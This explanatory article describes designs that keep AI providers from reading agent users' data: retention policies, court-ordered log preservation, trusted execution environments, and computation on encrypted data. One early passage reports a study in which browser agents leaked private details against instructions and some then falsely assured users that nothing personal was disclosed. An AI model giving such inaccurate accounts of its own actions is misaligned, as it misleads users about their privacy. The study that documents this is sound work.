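# Architectures That Keep an AI Provider from Seeing the User Data Its Agent Handles

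## What an agent sends to its provider and who can read it

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, reading data and using software tools on a user's behalf. The agent's app may run on the user's phone or laptop, but the model usually runs on servers controlled by the model provider, the company that operates the model and in most cases also trained it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are among the largest providers. Each step needs inference, which means running the trained model on an input to produce an output, so the agent must first send the input to the provider. An agent with access to a mailbox, a calendar and a browser therefore sends its provider whatever it reads there.

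Engineers have proposed several kinds of system that would let people use such an agent while keeping the text from the provider. To judge them, one needs to know what the provider receives without any precautions in place.

### One task in five requests

Suppose a doctor emails a patient that her blood test suggests a thyroid disorder and that she should see an endocrinologist within two weeks. The patient tells her agent to find a specialist and to move her work trip if the appointment clashes with it.

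Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that a model can use a tool only by outputting a tool call, a structured request to outside software. The model therefore cannot open the user's mailbox itself. The app runs the tool and sends the result back to the model in a new request, and this repeats until the model produces a final answer.

| Request | New text the app sends | What the model returns |
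|---|---|---|
| 1 | Her instruction and a list of available tools | A tool call to find the letter in her mailbox |
| 2 | The letter, with her name, date of birth, insurance number and blood values | A tool call to search for endocrinologists near her home |
| 3 | Names of specialists and their open appointment times | A tool call to read two weeks of her calendar |
| 4 | The calendar, with the trip to Chicago, the client's name, two colleagues and everything else in those weeks | Tool calls to book a slot and move the trip |
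| 5 | The booking confirmation and the changed calendar entry | A short message about what has changed |

The middle column lists only the new text in each request. Anthropic's standard interface is "stateless", according to the company's *Using the Messages API*, so the app sends the full history every time, and the letter is in four of the five requests. If every step adds an equal portion of text, *n* requests carry *n*(*n*+1)/2 portions. That is 15 for this task and 5,050 for a task of 100 steps, the limit in the smartphone-agent tests of *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (2026). The provider learns nothing new from the repeats, but the last request contains the whole task, so a provider that stores a copy of it still has all the text even if it deletes the other requests.

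Anthropic is also testing "message threads", where the app sends only the new messages and the provider stores the rest between requests, deleting it within an hour of the thread's last use.

A person who asks a chatbot the same question chooses what to type. She might write that her thyroid values are off and ask what kind of doctor she needs, leaving out her name and insurance number. The agent fetches the entire letter, and then a calendar that names many people who never agreed to this. Agents that work from the screen take in even more. In the phone study, the model received the current screenshot at every step, along with the instruction, the history so far and the user data available to it. A screenshot of a mail app also shows the subject lines of neighbouring messages.

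*As We May Search* (2026) notes that searching a private collection exposes data at several points: the query reveals what the user is looking for, the retrieved passages reveal the documents' contents, and the answer may repeat either. Many agents also keep a memory of notes from earlier tasks, which the app adds to later requests. The app could send a note about last year's surgery with the thyroid letter, whether or not the note is relevant.

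### The possible readers

Ordinary web encryption protects all this text as it crosses the internet. Someone must decrypt it at the other end, because a model in a standard deployment computes on readable text, and the provider may not be the only company involved in decrypting it. OpenAI states in its developer documentation that it uses a service from Cloudflare, a network company, to decrypt requests sent to its US and European regional addresses, and that this decryption happens inside the chosen region.

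The readers, actual or potential, are these:

- The provider's staff can read what the company stores and lets them open. OpenAI reserves the right, in cases of severe risk, to retain flagged content and have people review it, even for customers who have negotiated stricter terms.
- The provider's automated systems read far more than its staff do. By default OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) also lists ad personalization for its Free and Go plans among the uses of personal data.
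- The cloud host owns the machines. For customers who reach Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, the company that processes the data is Amazon.
- Resellers stand between the app and the provider. Kindo's *Messages API tool use* describes a gateway that passes tool calls and their results through to the provider upstream, so the medical letter would cross Kindo's servers as well. An employer can occupy a similar place: administrators of an OpenAI business account may access the content of its members.
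- Network observers, such as the owner of a café's Wi-Fi, see only encrypted traffic. Its timing and message sizes still form a side channel, a leak through something other than the content.
- Tool services receive whatever the tool call contains. The search engine gets the query and the clinic's booking site gets the patient's name, and each company applies its own retention rules.
- Intruders get what they can reach. OpenAI describes itself, in OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), as one of the world's most targeted organizations, with adversaries from criminal groups to state intelligence services.
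- Courts and governments can compel a provider to hand over what it has. OpenAI (2026) commits to giving governments user data only under valid legal process or in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury.

Tool services can infer private information from an agent's actions even when no message contains it. *AgentTell* (2026) studied browser agents that read private information on one website and then worked on another, with instructions from the user not to disclose it. In the study's opening example, agents that had read the user's affiliation chose the matching route through the second site in 90.3% of sessions. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent's final message falsely assured the user that it had disclosed nothing personal. Similarly, if an agent goes straight to the thyroid department on a clinic's site, the clinic could infer that the user may have a thyroid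 problem, even if the letter is hidden from the model provider.

No single design stops every reader on the list, and two systems called "private" can protect against almost entirely different threats. Designers therefore start from a threat model, a statement of who might try to read the data and what powers they have. *PrivWeb* (2025), a tool for protecting on-screen data from web agents, assumes that the user's computer and browser are secure. It treats the agent as "honest-but-curious", meaning that it does its job but may collect too much data or pass data to third parties or its own developers. The threat model excludes network attackers and malicious browser extensions.

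### Promise and inability

A provider can promise not to read a user's data, or it can design its system so that it is unable to. A promise protects the data only while the company is willing, competent and legally free to keep it. A technical barrier, if it works, still protects the data after a change of management or a subpoena. It works only under a particular threat model, though, because hardware has flaws and users still have to trust whoever wrote the software.

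In a November 2025 statement, OpenAI said its long-term plans included client-side encryption, in which the user's device holds the key, to make chats "inaccessible to anyone else, even OpenAI". This would protect stored chats but would not by itself protect data during inference, because the model still needs readable text. The statement also describes automated safety systems that may escalate serious cases to human reviewers, so OpenAI would still have some way to read the content.

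The strictest promise in common use is zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's commitment not to store prompts and answers after a request. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company does not store them "at rest", meaning on disk or in other lasting storage, once it has returned the response. While the request is running, the provider's machines handle the letter in readable form, as they would without the agreement. ZDR is therefore weak protection against someone who has access during the request, and much stronger protection against someone who gains access later, such as an intruder the next month or a litigant the next year.

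The arrangement also has exceptions. Anthropic may keep data where the law requires it and flagged sessions for up to two years, and it always keeps the results of its safety classifiers. Consumer plans do not qualify, and Anthropic by default requires 30 days' retention for its most capable models. OpenAI can withdraw the arrangement for particular models and customers on written notice. A customer cannot see from outside whether the setting took effect, and a software fault could disable it without the customer knowing.

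Providers keep more data from agents than from plain question-and-answer use, because many of the features agents rely on need storage. Anthropic's hosted agent service keeps session transcripts until the customer deletes them, and its code-execution tool keeps data for up to 30 days. OpenAI's agents interface stores the state of a task until someone deletes it, and does not qualify for zero data retention (ZDR). Neither company's data-retention promise covers the outside tools an agent uses.

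The patient in the example would have a hard time finding out which case is hers, because the app could look identical in either. If the developer of her app used Anthropic's plain message interface under ZDR, with an eligible model and tools that run on her device, the five requests would normally leave no stored prompts or answers at Anthropic. If the developer used the hosted agent service instead, her letter and her calendar would stay on Anthropic's servers until the developer removed them.

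### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that they had infringed its copyright by using its articles to build AI systems. Other news organizations joined, and they wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence. OpenAI had committed to erasing deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it had to keep them for legal or security reasons.

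The legal exception soon mattered in a copyright case. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang denied a request for wholesale preservation and asked whether OpenAI could segregate or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May the company had not told her it would do so without a court order. On May 13, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), Wang directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even when a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

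Two weeks later she told the parties that the order was "not forever" and that the data would not become public, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). District Judge Sidney H. Stein upheld the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that part of his reasoning was a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete their chats because they were using the model to infringe copyright.

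OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the court's preservation order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans. It also covered API customers without a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, which would include developers who had built agents on the API. Enterprise customers were exempt because the court clarified that the order excluded them, though a judge could have decided differently. Customers with ZDR were unaffected because OpenAI had no logs of their data to preserve. OpenAI still had the technical means to start keeping such logs, since the text passed through its machines in readable form.

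The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's continuing duty to preserve logs as of September 26, 2025. OpenAI still had to preserve the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. In October 2025, OpenAI said that a small, audited legal and security team could still access the remaining data from April to September 2025.

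By then the plaintiffs wanted a different set of chats, 20 million consumer conversations sampled at random from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI (2025) objected that the plaintiffs themselves had conceded that more than 99.99% of these were irrelevant to the infringement claims. It had offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats, but Wang rejected the offer (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). Stein affirmed her orders on January 5, 2026, finding that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the material (MLex, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026).

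OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it complied, under access controls and after a process meant to remove identifying details. It adds that Anthropic had agreed to produce five million user conversations in other litigation. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the news outlets asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had hidden and destroyed evidence, including evidence about its logs (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026).

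OpenAI contested the preservation order and the demand for the 20 million chats, and lost both disputes. Ryan Kriger, a University of Vermont lecturer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, argued that a company that really cared about privacy would not have collected all this data in the first place. That is a little unfair to a chat service, whose users expect to find last week's chats saved. The criticism applies better to an agent's logs, since the patient needs her appointment and has no use for four stored copies of her letter.

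### Four families of design

Some designs divide the work between the user's device and the cloud. *PAAC* (2026), for example, uses a small model on the device and sends sanitized text to a larger one. Private inference runs the large model inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts and isolates so the machine's operator cannot read it. Homomorphic encryption and related mathematical methods let a server compute on data that stays encrypted, but *As We May Search* considers their overhead impractical for interactive search. Data minimization means sending or keeping only the data a task needs, which for the patient's second request would be the word "endocrinologist" and a postcode.

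## Design documents: how isolated hardware is meant to keep the provider out

Private inference is meant to protect text while the model processes it, when ordinary encryption no longer does. The model runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the surrounding system is designed to prevent the provider from reading prompts or answers. Most of what outsiders know about these systems comes from design documents by the companies that build them. These documents can show that the reasoning is sound if certain assumptions are true, but not that the machines in the data center match the description.

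### Memory encryption and measurement

A cloud server usually runs several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. A program called the hypervisor divides the hardware between them, and on an ordinary server, whoever controls the hypervisor can read every virtual machine's memory. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), SEV-SNP, a feature of AMD's server processors, encrypts each virtual machine's memory so that the hypervisor cannot decrypt it. The processor keeps the keys and decrypts data only inside the chip, so an administrator who copied the memory that held the patient's letter could not read the letter.

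Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) points out that the barrier has to be in hardware because an administrator could disable a software barrier with other software. The hardware must also switch off debugging tools, which would otherwise let someone watch the program run.

Encrypted memory keeps the operator out, but the patient still has no idea what program is running there. Measurement deals with this. As the machine starts, it computes a hash of each piece of software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing one character in the file produces a completely different fingerprint. The machine then folds the fingerprints into a running value:

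*m*ᵢ = H(*m*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(*c*ᵢ))

Here H is the hash function, *c*ᵢ is the *i*-th component, and ‖ joins two values end to end. The final value depends on every component and on the order of loading, so swapping any component changes it. The hardware signs this value with a key whose certificate leads back to the chip's manufacturer, and the signed statement is called the attestation.

An attestation identifies the program a server is running but does not show whether that program is safe. A server that copies every prompt to a file can produce a genuine attestation of the software that does the copying. The designs therefore add a transparency log, a public record of approved software. The company can add entries to the log but cannot remove them undetected. Researchers examine the listed software, and the user's device communicates only with servers running it.

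### The appointment request, step by step

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for the model on an iPhone or a Mac. It treats the whole server as the protected area. Suppose the patient's agent ran on this system, and take the second request of her task, the one with the doctor's letter in it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* implies the following sequence:

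1. The phone asks for servers. A load balancer, the machine that spreads work across the data center, returns a small set that are likely to be free. It has no information about who is asking.
2. The phone checks each server's certificate and attestation and compares the measured software with the public log. It excludes any server that fails.
3. The phone encrypts the request and locks the encryption key so that only the servers that passed can open it. Their private keys are in the Secure Enclave, a separate part of the chip that cannot export them.
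4. The encrypted request travels through a relay, run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
5. A server decrypts the request and runs the model on it.
6. The answer, in this case a tool call to search for endocrinologists, goes back to the phone. The server deletes the data. Each time it restarts, it also discards the random key to its data storage, which makes any leftovers unreadable.

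The ban on exporting keys in step 3 is essential. If another machine could copy the private key, it could impersonate the genuine server, according to a talk summary from the conference organizer AI Engineer.

Apple must also stop strangers from using its servers, but an ordinary login would link the patient's request to her account, so Apple uses single-use tokens based on blind signatures. In the textbook version, the issuer has a public modulus *N*, a public exponent *e* and a private exponent *d*. The phone picks a token *t* and a random number *r*, and sends the issuer *t*·*r*ᵉ mod *N*. The issuer confirms that the device is entitled to the service and raises this number to the power *d*. Because *r*ᵉᵈ equals *r* modulo *N*, the result is *t*ᵈ·*r*. The phone divides by *r* and keeps *t*ᵈ, a valid signature on a token that the issuer has never seen. When the phone later uses the token,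 the server can verify the signature but cannot match it to the device that obtained it.

Each party then learns only part of what happened:

| Party | What it can learn | What the design hides from it |
|---|---|---|
| Relay operator | The phone's internet address, and the timing and size of messages | The text |
| Token issuer | That the device asked for tokens | Which requests used them |
| Load balancer | Which model the request needs | The text and the sender |
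| Software on the chosen server | The entire letter | The phone's address and account |

The letter contains the patient's name and insurance number, so the server's software handles her identity regardless of the relay. The relay and the tokens protect her from targeting, so an attacker who has broken into one server should be unable to steer her requests to it. But relays can leak. Auditors of Google's similar system found a timing side channel that could unmask users under certain conditions, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025).

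### What Apple's five requirements rule out

Apple built the system around five requirements, and each excludes something that is normal in a data center.

- *Stateless computation* means that the server uses personal data only to fulfill the request and keeps nothing afterwards. This rules out training on the letter, saving it for debugging, and keeping the 30-day abuse-monitoring logs that OpenAI keeps by default.
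- *Enforceable guarantees* rule out any component that could break the privacy promise and that Apple can restrain only by policy. Apple's example is a load balancer that decrypts web traffic and ends up logging thousands of requests while an engineer hunts for a fault. In Private Cloud Compute the load balancers have no decryption keys.
- *No privileged runtime access* rules out the emergency login that administrators use during an outage. The servers have no remote command line and no general-purpose logging. Staff get a fixed list of metrics that Apple has reviewed in advance, which presumably makes some faults harder to find.
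- *Non-targetability* rules out a cheap attack on one chosen person. It covers the supply chain as well as the relay: Apple takes high-resolution images of server components before sealing the machines, and an outside observer monitors the process.
- *Verifiable transparency* rules out secret versions of the software. Apple undertakes to publish every production build, and its devices send data only to servers that can attest to a listed one.

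Without verifiable transparency, users would have to take Apple's word that the other four requirements are met, for example that there is no login or that data is deleted, much as customers with zero data retention have to take the provider's word.

### Bringing the GPU inside, and what it costs

Large models need GPUs or similar accelerators, chips that do many calculations at once. One Google analysis service that ran only on ordinary processors inside TEEs used a model with 4 billion parameters, and speed and memory became serious obstacles for models above about 20 billion. A GPU is usually a separate device, so the user's data must cross a connection that the machine's owner could tap.

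Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a protected mode that shields data from the host. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) explains that the processor's trusted execution environment (TEE) encrypts the data before sending it to the GPU, which decrypts it only in a region of its own memory that hardware firewalls close off from the host. If the accelerator has no such mode, engineers can attach it to the processor's TEE so that nothing else on the machine can reach it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is "not airtight", because the data crosses the connection unencrypted.

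Google mostly uses its own accelerators, called TPUs. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (Google, 2025) describes the TPU servers as a hardened platform with properties "comparable to a typical TEE", partly because nobody can open a command line on them. This is a weaker claim than Google makes about its AMD machines, where the processor encrypts the memory. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced two new chips in November 2026. TPU 8tx is for confidential AI processing and has data protection in the hardware, according to *Google launches TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max for artificial intelligence* (Radar Digital, 2026).

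This encryption takes time, but the measured slowdown on NVIDIA's chips is small. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, ran language models with the protected mode on and off. The slowdown stayed below 7% for most typical queries and fell almost to zero with larger models and longer texts. The GPU calculated at nearly full speed, and most of the delay came from moving data between the processor and the GPU. A larger model does more calculation for each byte moved, so the transfers take up a smaller share of the total time.

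This is encouraging for agents, whose requests are long. But the team included staff of Phala, a company that sells confidential computing, and the largest model it tested had 70 billion parameters. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of 2025 at hundreds of billions to a few trillion. Models of that size run across many GPUs, so the connections between the GPUs need protection too. The *Confidential Inference Systems* paper leaves that problem out of scope.

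### Google's and Meta's versions

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025. Google first used it for Magic Cue suggestions on Pixel 10 phones and to summarize recordings in more languages, according to Yagnik (2025), in *Private AI Compute*. The design is close to Apple's, with outside relays, anonymous tokens and no administrator access to user data.

The 2025 version differed from Apple's in how the phone checked the servers. An internal Google service compared each server's attestation with Google's reference values and gave a secret key to the servers that passed. The phone accepted any server that could prove it held such a key. Behind that first server, each machine checked the next, as far as the TPUs that ran the Gemini model. Users therefore had to trust Google to make the comparison honestly. Google said it planned to allow outside inspection of the attestation evidence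 in later releases.

Google also published less than Apple. Its public ledger contained fingerprints of the server programs, while Apple undertook to release the programs themselves. A researcher can use a fingerprint to confirm that two copies of a program are identical, but not to find out what the program does. Google instead gave source code and programs to outside auditors. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* that by September 2026 Google had published a new technical brief, a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of an independent audit. Phones will be able to verify the software before they send personal data.

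Meta announced Private Processing for WhatsApp in April 2025, for features such as summaries of unread messages. WhatsApp encrypts messages between users' devices so that Meta cannot read them, and sending them to an ordinary cloud model would have removed that protection. Meta's design uses confidential virtual machines and GPUs in protected mode, with anonymous credentials and a third-party relay. The phone compares the server's attestation with a ledger that a separate company keeps, so Meta could not tamper with the ledger without that company's help. On this point Meta's design requires less trust than Apple's, since Apple runs its own log.

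### Three parties who do not trust each other

In Apple's 2024 system, one company supplied the phone, the model and the servers. Many agents involve more companies. Anthropic and the AI security firm Pattern Labs distinguish between the model owner, the data owner and the service provider that runs the machines. If the patient's agent uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic is the model owner, the patient is the data owner and Amazon is the service provider.

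Anthropic would not want Amazon to be able to copy the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, which are expensive to produce. The patient does not want either company to read her letter. Amazon would like to show Anthropic and the patient that it cannot see the weights or the letter.

The weights reach the machine through a procedure called key release. The model owner stores the weights encrypted and keeps the decryption key in a separate key management system. When the TEE starts, it creates a new key pair and sends the key system an attestation that includes the public key. The key system checks that the measurement matches the approved program, then encrypts the weights' decryption key so that only this TEE can open it. The patient's phone likewise checks the server's attestation before encrypting her letter to it. Red Hat calls the combination mutual attestation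 because the model owner and the user each check the machine before trusting it.

A system can protect the model's weights without protecting the user's data. In one arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the service provider decrypts the user's request on arrival and passes the plain text into the TEE. The weights remain secret and the model owner can't see the request, but the service provider can read it. A seller could accurately call this confidential inference, but the user needs the stricter arrangement, in which nothing outside the TEE can decrypt the request.

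Another difficulty is trusting the program inside the TEE, which handles everyone's secrets. If Anthropic alone compiled it, neither the patient nor Amazon could be sure that Anthropic had not added a way to copy the letters. The strongest remedy is a reproducible build, in which all parties compile the same published source code and check that they get exactly the same program. Cohere, a Canadian model developer, plans to open-source the software behind its confidential service so that auditors can check that it does not log or leak data (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*).

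*Confidential Inference Systems* presents a reference design and a list of risks. It does not describe how Claude runs today.

### Apple moves into Google's data centers

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to machines it does not own. Apple had built its new models with technology from Google's Gemini family, and the most demanding work, "including agentic tool-use and complex reasoning", was to run on NVIDIA GPUs in Google Cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* keeps the five requirements unchanged. But the original argument relied on Apple's own chips and supply chain, and Apple has neither in Google's data centers, where the new servers combine Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip.

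Apple's first safeguard is to base software attestation on at least two roots of trust from separate vendors, for any component an attacker could use to extract user data. A root of trust is the hardware at the start of the chain of signatures, which everyone has to trust without further proof. Google Cloud describes Titan as the root for its own infrastructure. If Titan were the only root, Google would be using its own chip to vouch for machines in its own buildings. With a second, independent root, defeating one would not be enough to forge an attestation.

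The second addition is an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware that belongs to the system. Researchers with physical access to servers have extracted attestation keys from genuine chips, and an attacker with such a key could pass off an unprotected computer as a protected one. If phones accept only machines in the ledger, a key from a chip bought elsewhere is useless, and the attacker would need a listed machine inside a guarded data center.

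Apple also does not rely on confidential computing alone. It includes the firmware and the host's operating system in what outsiders must be able to inspect, although in theory the TEE protects data even from a malicious host. The server's keys are in a separate virtual machine that receives no outside input, so a flaw in the software that reads incoming requests would not immediately expose them.

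Apple still controls the software, and its devices accept only programs that Apple has approved. Apple said the system would be "gradually ramping" towards the full set of protections during a summer preview, so early users had fewer protections than the document describes.

Other developers can build something similar on a smaller scale with Google Cloud's software kits, which let an app confirm what is running in a TEE and then open an encrypted channel to it.

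### Agents need a memory

A design that erases everything after each answer suits a single question, but the patient's task takes five requests, and the calendar step depends on the letter. If the server erases its data each time, only her phone has the history, and it must resend all of it with every request. The task stops if the phone runs out of battery, and nothing carries over to next month, when she asks the agent to arrange the follow-up.

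Google ran into the same limit with Private AI Compute, which erased all context at the end of a task. Google says workarounds such as lists of facts about the user did not give an assistant enough information. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a persistent memory in September. Each user gets an encrypted database in the cloud, and only the user's devices hold the keys. When the model needs the memory, the device opens an encrypted channel to a TEE. The TEE decrypts the data in its isolated memory, handles the request, saves any new context, and encrypts everything again.

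Pogorelec reports that Google presents uses such as resuming a conversation on another device as examples of what the architecture could do. These uses are not yet products. TikTok has a comparable plan. *Private AI* (Sun and Guzzo, 2026) lists private storage under a user-controlled key among the goals of the company's open-source system.

If this memory works as described, it would have changed the outcome of a case like the New York Times lawsuit. A court could order Google to preserve the database, but Google would have no readable text to hand over.

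The memory also creates risks that a stateless server does not have. An attacker who breaks into a TEE while a memory is open could get years of personal data, rather than only the requests in progress. Attackers can also steal stored ciphertext now and decrypt it later if someone finds the key or breaks the cipher. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of this risk for model weights, and it applies equally to a medical history.

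The keys cause difficulties too. If the user wants the same memory on a phone and a laptop, both devices must be able to unlock it, so the user must also trust the method for sharing keys. And if the keys never leave the devices, the agent cannot open its memory while all of them are offline, which would be inconvenient for a task meant to run overnight.

### What the argument assumes

The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, aims to reduce the operator's access enough that an attack is no longer "economically or logically viable". Even this fairly modest aim depends on several parties doing their jobs.

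The chip maker must keep its signing keys secret and build hardware that measures software correctly. If it fails at either, every later check can pass without protecting the user's data. Users and most companies cannot test for such failures. Apple's second root of trust reduces the dependence on any single manufacturer, but users must still trust the companies that make the chips.

The code must also be sound, because attestation shows that the server loaded the listed program, not that the program is free of bugs. If an attacker used a flaw in the software that reads requests to take over the TEE, the attestation would still match the log, because the measurement doesn't cover changes made after loading.

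Software updates are perhaps the weakest point, because they never stop. Apple allows itself up to 90 days between adding a release to the transparency log and publishing it. During that time, a phone may send data to a program that no outside researcher has been able to read. If the program turned out to be malicious, the log would preserve the evidence, but the data would already have been taken, so the log mainly deters a company that cares about being caught.

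A retired release with a known flaw still produces genuine attestations, and an attacker can run it, so someone has to remove it from the approved list promptly.

The device that performs the checks also runs software, and at Apple and Google the same company writes the software on both sides. A determined provider could update the phone to skip the comparison. In *confidential processing*, jer and extro (2026) address this in their small journal app by compiling the expected values into its open-source release, so they cannot change what the app accepts without visibly shipping a new version to everyone. The app also refuses processors with outdated firmware, and it sends nothing if any check fails. This works for an app whose source code people can read and build themselves, but few people could do the same with their phone's operating system.

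### Tool calls leave the protected boundary

Even if every assumption holds, private inference protects the text only while it is on the device, in transit or inside the TEE. An agent must release some of the data to act on the outside world.

In the patient's task, her phone decrypts each tool call and passes it on, so the search engine and the clinic's booking site receive as much data as they would without the TEE. The designs could not prevent this without making the agent useless. Apple's rule that the system may use data only to fulfill the user's request also allows it, because the patient asked the agent to make the booking.

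If the agent runs its tools in the data center rather than on the phone, the TEE needs to connect to outside services. In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, its only outside connection is a tunnel through the host machine, which belongs to the service provider. Encryption can hide the contents from the host, but the host still needs the destination address to deliver them. An operator who sees a connection to a thyroid clinic can infer something about the patient without reading the contents.

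Google's rule is that no user data leaves the protected environment "without explicit user intent or action". This is clear enough when someone taps a button to summarize a recording, but much less clear when an agent makes forty tool calls in response to one sentence. The patient who asked for an appointment did not explicitly approve a search that combines her postcode with a medical specialty, though she would probably expect one.

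The provider may also own the tools the agent uses. If the patient uses Gmail and Google Search, Google already stores the doctor's letter in a form its systems can read, and it receives the search for an endocrinologist as plain text. Private AI Compute would keep the letter out of one more set of Google's machines and hide what the model inferred from the letter.

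## Mathematical guarantees: computing on data that stays encrypted

Inside a trusted execution environment, the patient's letter is readable while the model processes it, and only the hardware keeps other people from reading it. Two branches of cryptography remove the need to trust a chip. In secure multi-party computation (MPC), the user's device splits the data into random-looking pieces and sends them to servers that must not pool them. In homomorphic encryption (HE), one server calculates on encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted answer that only the device can decrypt.

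### Splitting a number between servers

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Suppose one of these numbers is 7 and the model must multiply it by a weight of 3. The device splits 7 into 12 and −5 and sends one share to each of two servers. The first server calculates 3 × 12 = 36, and the second calculates 3 × (−5) = −15. The device adds the results to get 21, which is 3 × 7, without either server receiving the 7.

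The same trick works for any weighted sum. If the device splits each input *x*ᵢ into *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ, then

Σ*w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ = Σ*w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ + Σ*w*ᵢ*b*ᵢ

and each server can work out its own half alone. Weighted sums like these make up most of a language model's arithmetic.

With ordinary whole numbers, someone who saw a share of 12 could guess that the secret is small. Real systems therefore calculate modulo a large number such as 2⁶⁴, so values wrap around like the hours on a clock. The device picks the first share at random from the whole range and subtracts it from the secret to get the second.

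The example also assumes that both servers know the weight. If the provider wants to hide its weights from the other server, it must split them too, and the servers must then exchange messages to multiply. One round of messages is enough if random numbers are prepared in advance, according to *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026), a review of 62 systems.

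### Calculating on an encrypted number

Most HE systems for language models use a scheme called CKKS. The device has a secret key *s*. To encrypt a message *m*, it picks a random number *a* and a small random error *e*, and sends the server the pair (*a*, *b*), where

*b* = −*a*·*s* + *m* + *e* (mod *Q*)

To decrypt, the device computes *a*·*s* + *b*, which leaves *m* + *e*.

With *Q* = 10,000 and *s* = 13, the device scales 7 up to 700 so that the error will have little effect, then picks *a* = 4,321 and *e* = 2, which gives *b* = 4,529. The server multiplies *a* and *b* by 3 and gets 2,963 and 3,587 after wrapping around at 10,000. The device computes 2,963 × 13 + 3,587 = 42,106, which is 2,106 modulo 10,000. Dividing by 100 gives 21.06, which rounds to 21, the product of 3 and 7.

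Anyone could guess a key of 13, so in real systems *a*, *b* and *s* are polynomials with tens of thousands of coefficients. Without the error, an attacker who knew a few of the messages could find the key by ordinary algebra.

Each multiplication uses up part of the modulus *Q*, so after a limited number in a row the server must "bootstrap" the ciphertext, a slow operation that refreshes it without revealing its contents. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) allowed 13 multiplications in a row. When it ran one layer of the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3-8B on an ordinary processor, bootstrapping took 360 of the 478 seconds.

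### The steps that are not weighted sums

A model applies activation functions between the weighted sums. A simple one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so ReLU(7) is 7. But if the two servers hold 7 as the shares 12 and −5 and each applies ReLU to its own share, the results are 12 and 0, which add up to 12. To get the right answer, the servers must jointly compute the sign of the hidden number without either of them learning it, which takes several rounds of messages.

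Softmax is harder still. The model uses it to decide how much attention to give each earlier token:

softmax(*z*)ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

A CKKS server can only add and multiply, so it can't compute an exponential or a division directly. Engineers approximate such functions with polynomials, which need only these two operations. For the activation function GELU, *MOAI* (2026) uses a polynomial of degree 23 that is accurate for inputs between −20 and 10. A wider range needs a higher degree. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), who built the open-source HE system Themis, give a standard bound in which the sufficient degree grows in proportion to the width of the range.

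A few extreme values therefore slow the whole calculation. One remedy is to rotate the list of numbers so that no entry stands out. For example, a suitable rotation turns (0, 0, 0, 10) into (5, −5, −5, 5). Engineers can adjust the weights in advance to compensate for the rotation.

Weighted sums take most of the time in ordinary inference, but under encryption the nonlinear steps take longer. In *ROSETTA*, Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that these steps took more than 70% of the time Cachemir needed to generate text. They cut the time for a softmax over 1,024 scores from 44.1 to 22.2 seconds by moving the division to a second encryption scheme that can look up values in a table.

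On average, the approximations make the model only slightly worse. With ROSETTA, Llama-3-8B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, rose by 1.6%. But a polynomial can be very inaccurate outside the range it was built for. Fan and colleagues set their ranges from samples of general text and added safety margins, because the samples could not guarantee that every input would fit. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) reports that the encrypted model sometimes picked a different token than the unencrypted model did. This might not matter in an essay, but in a tool call it could make the agent book an appointment on the wrong day.

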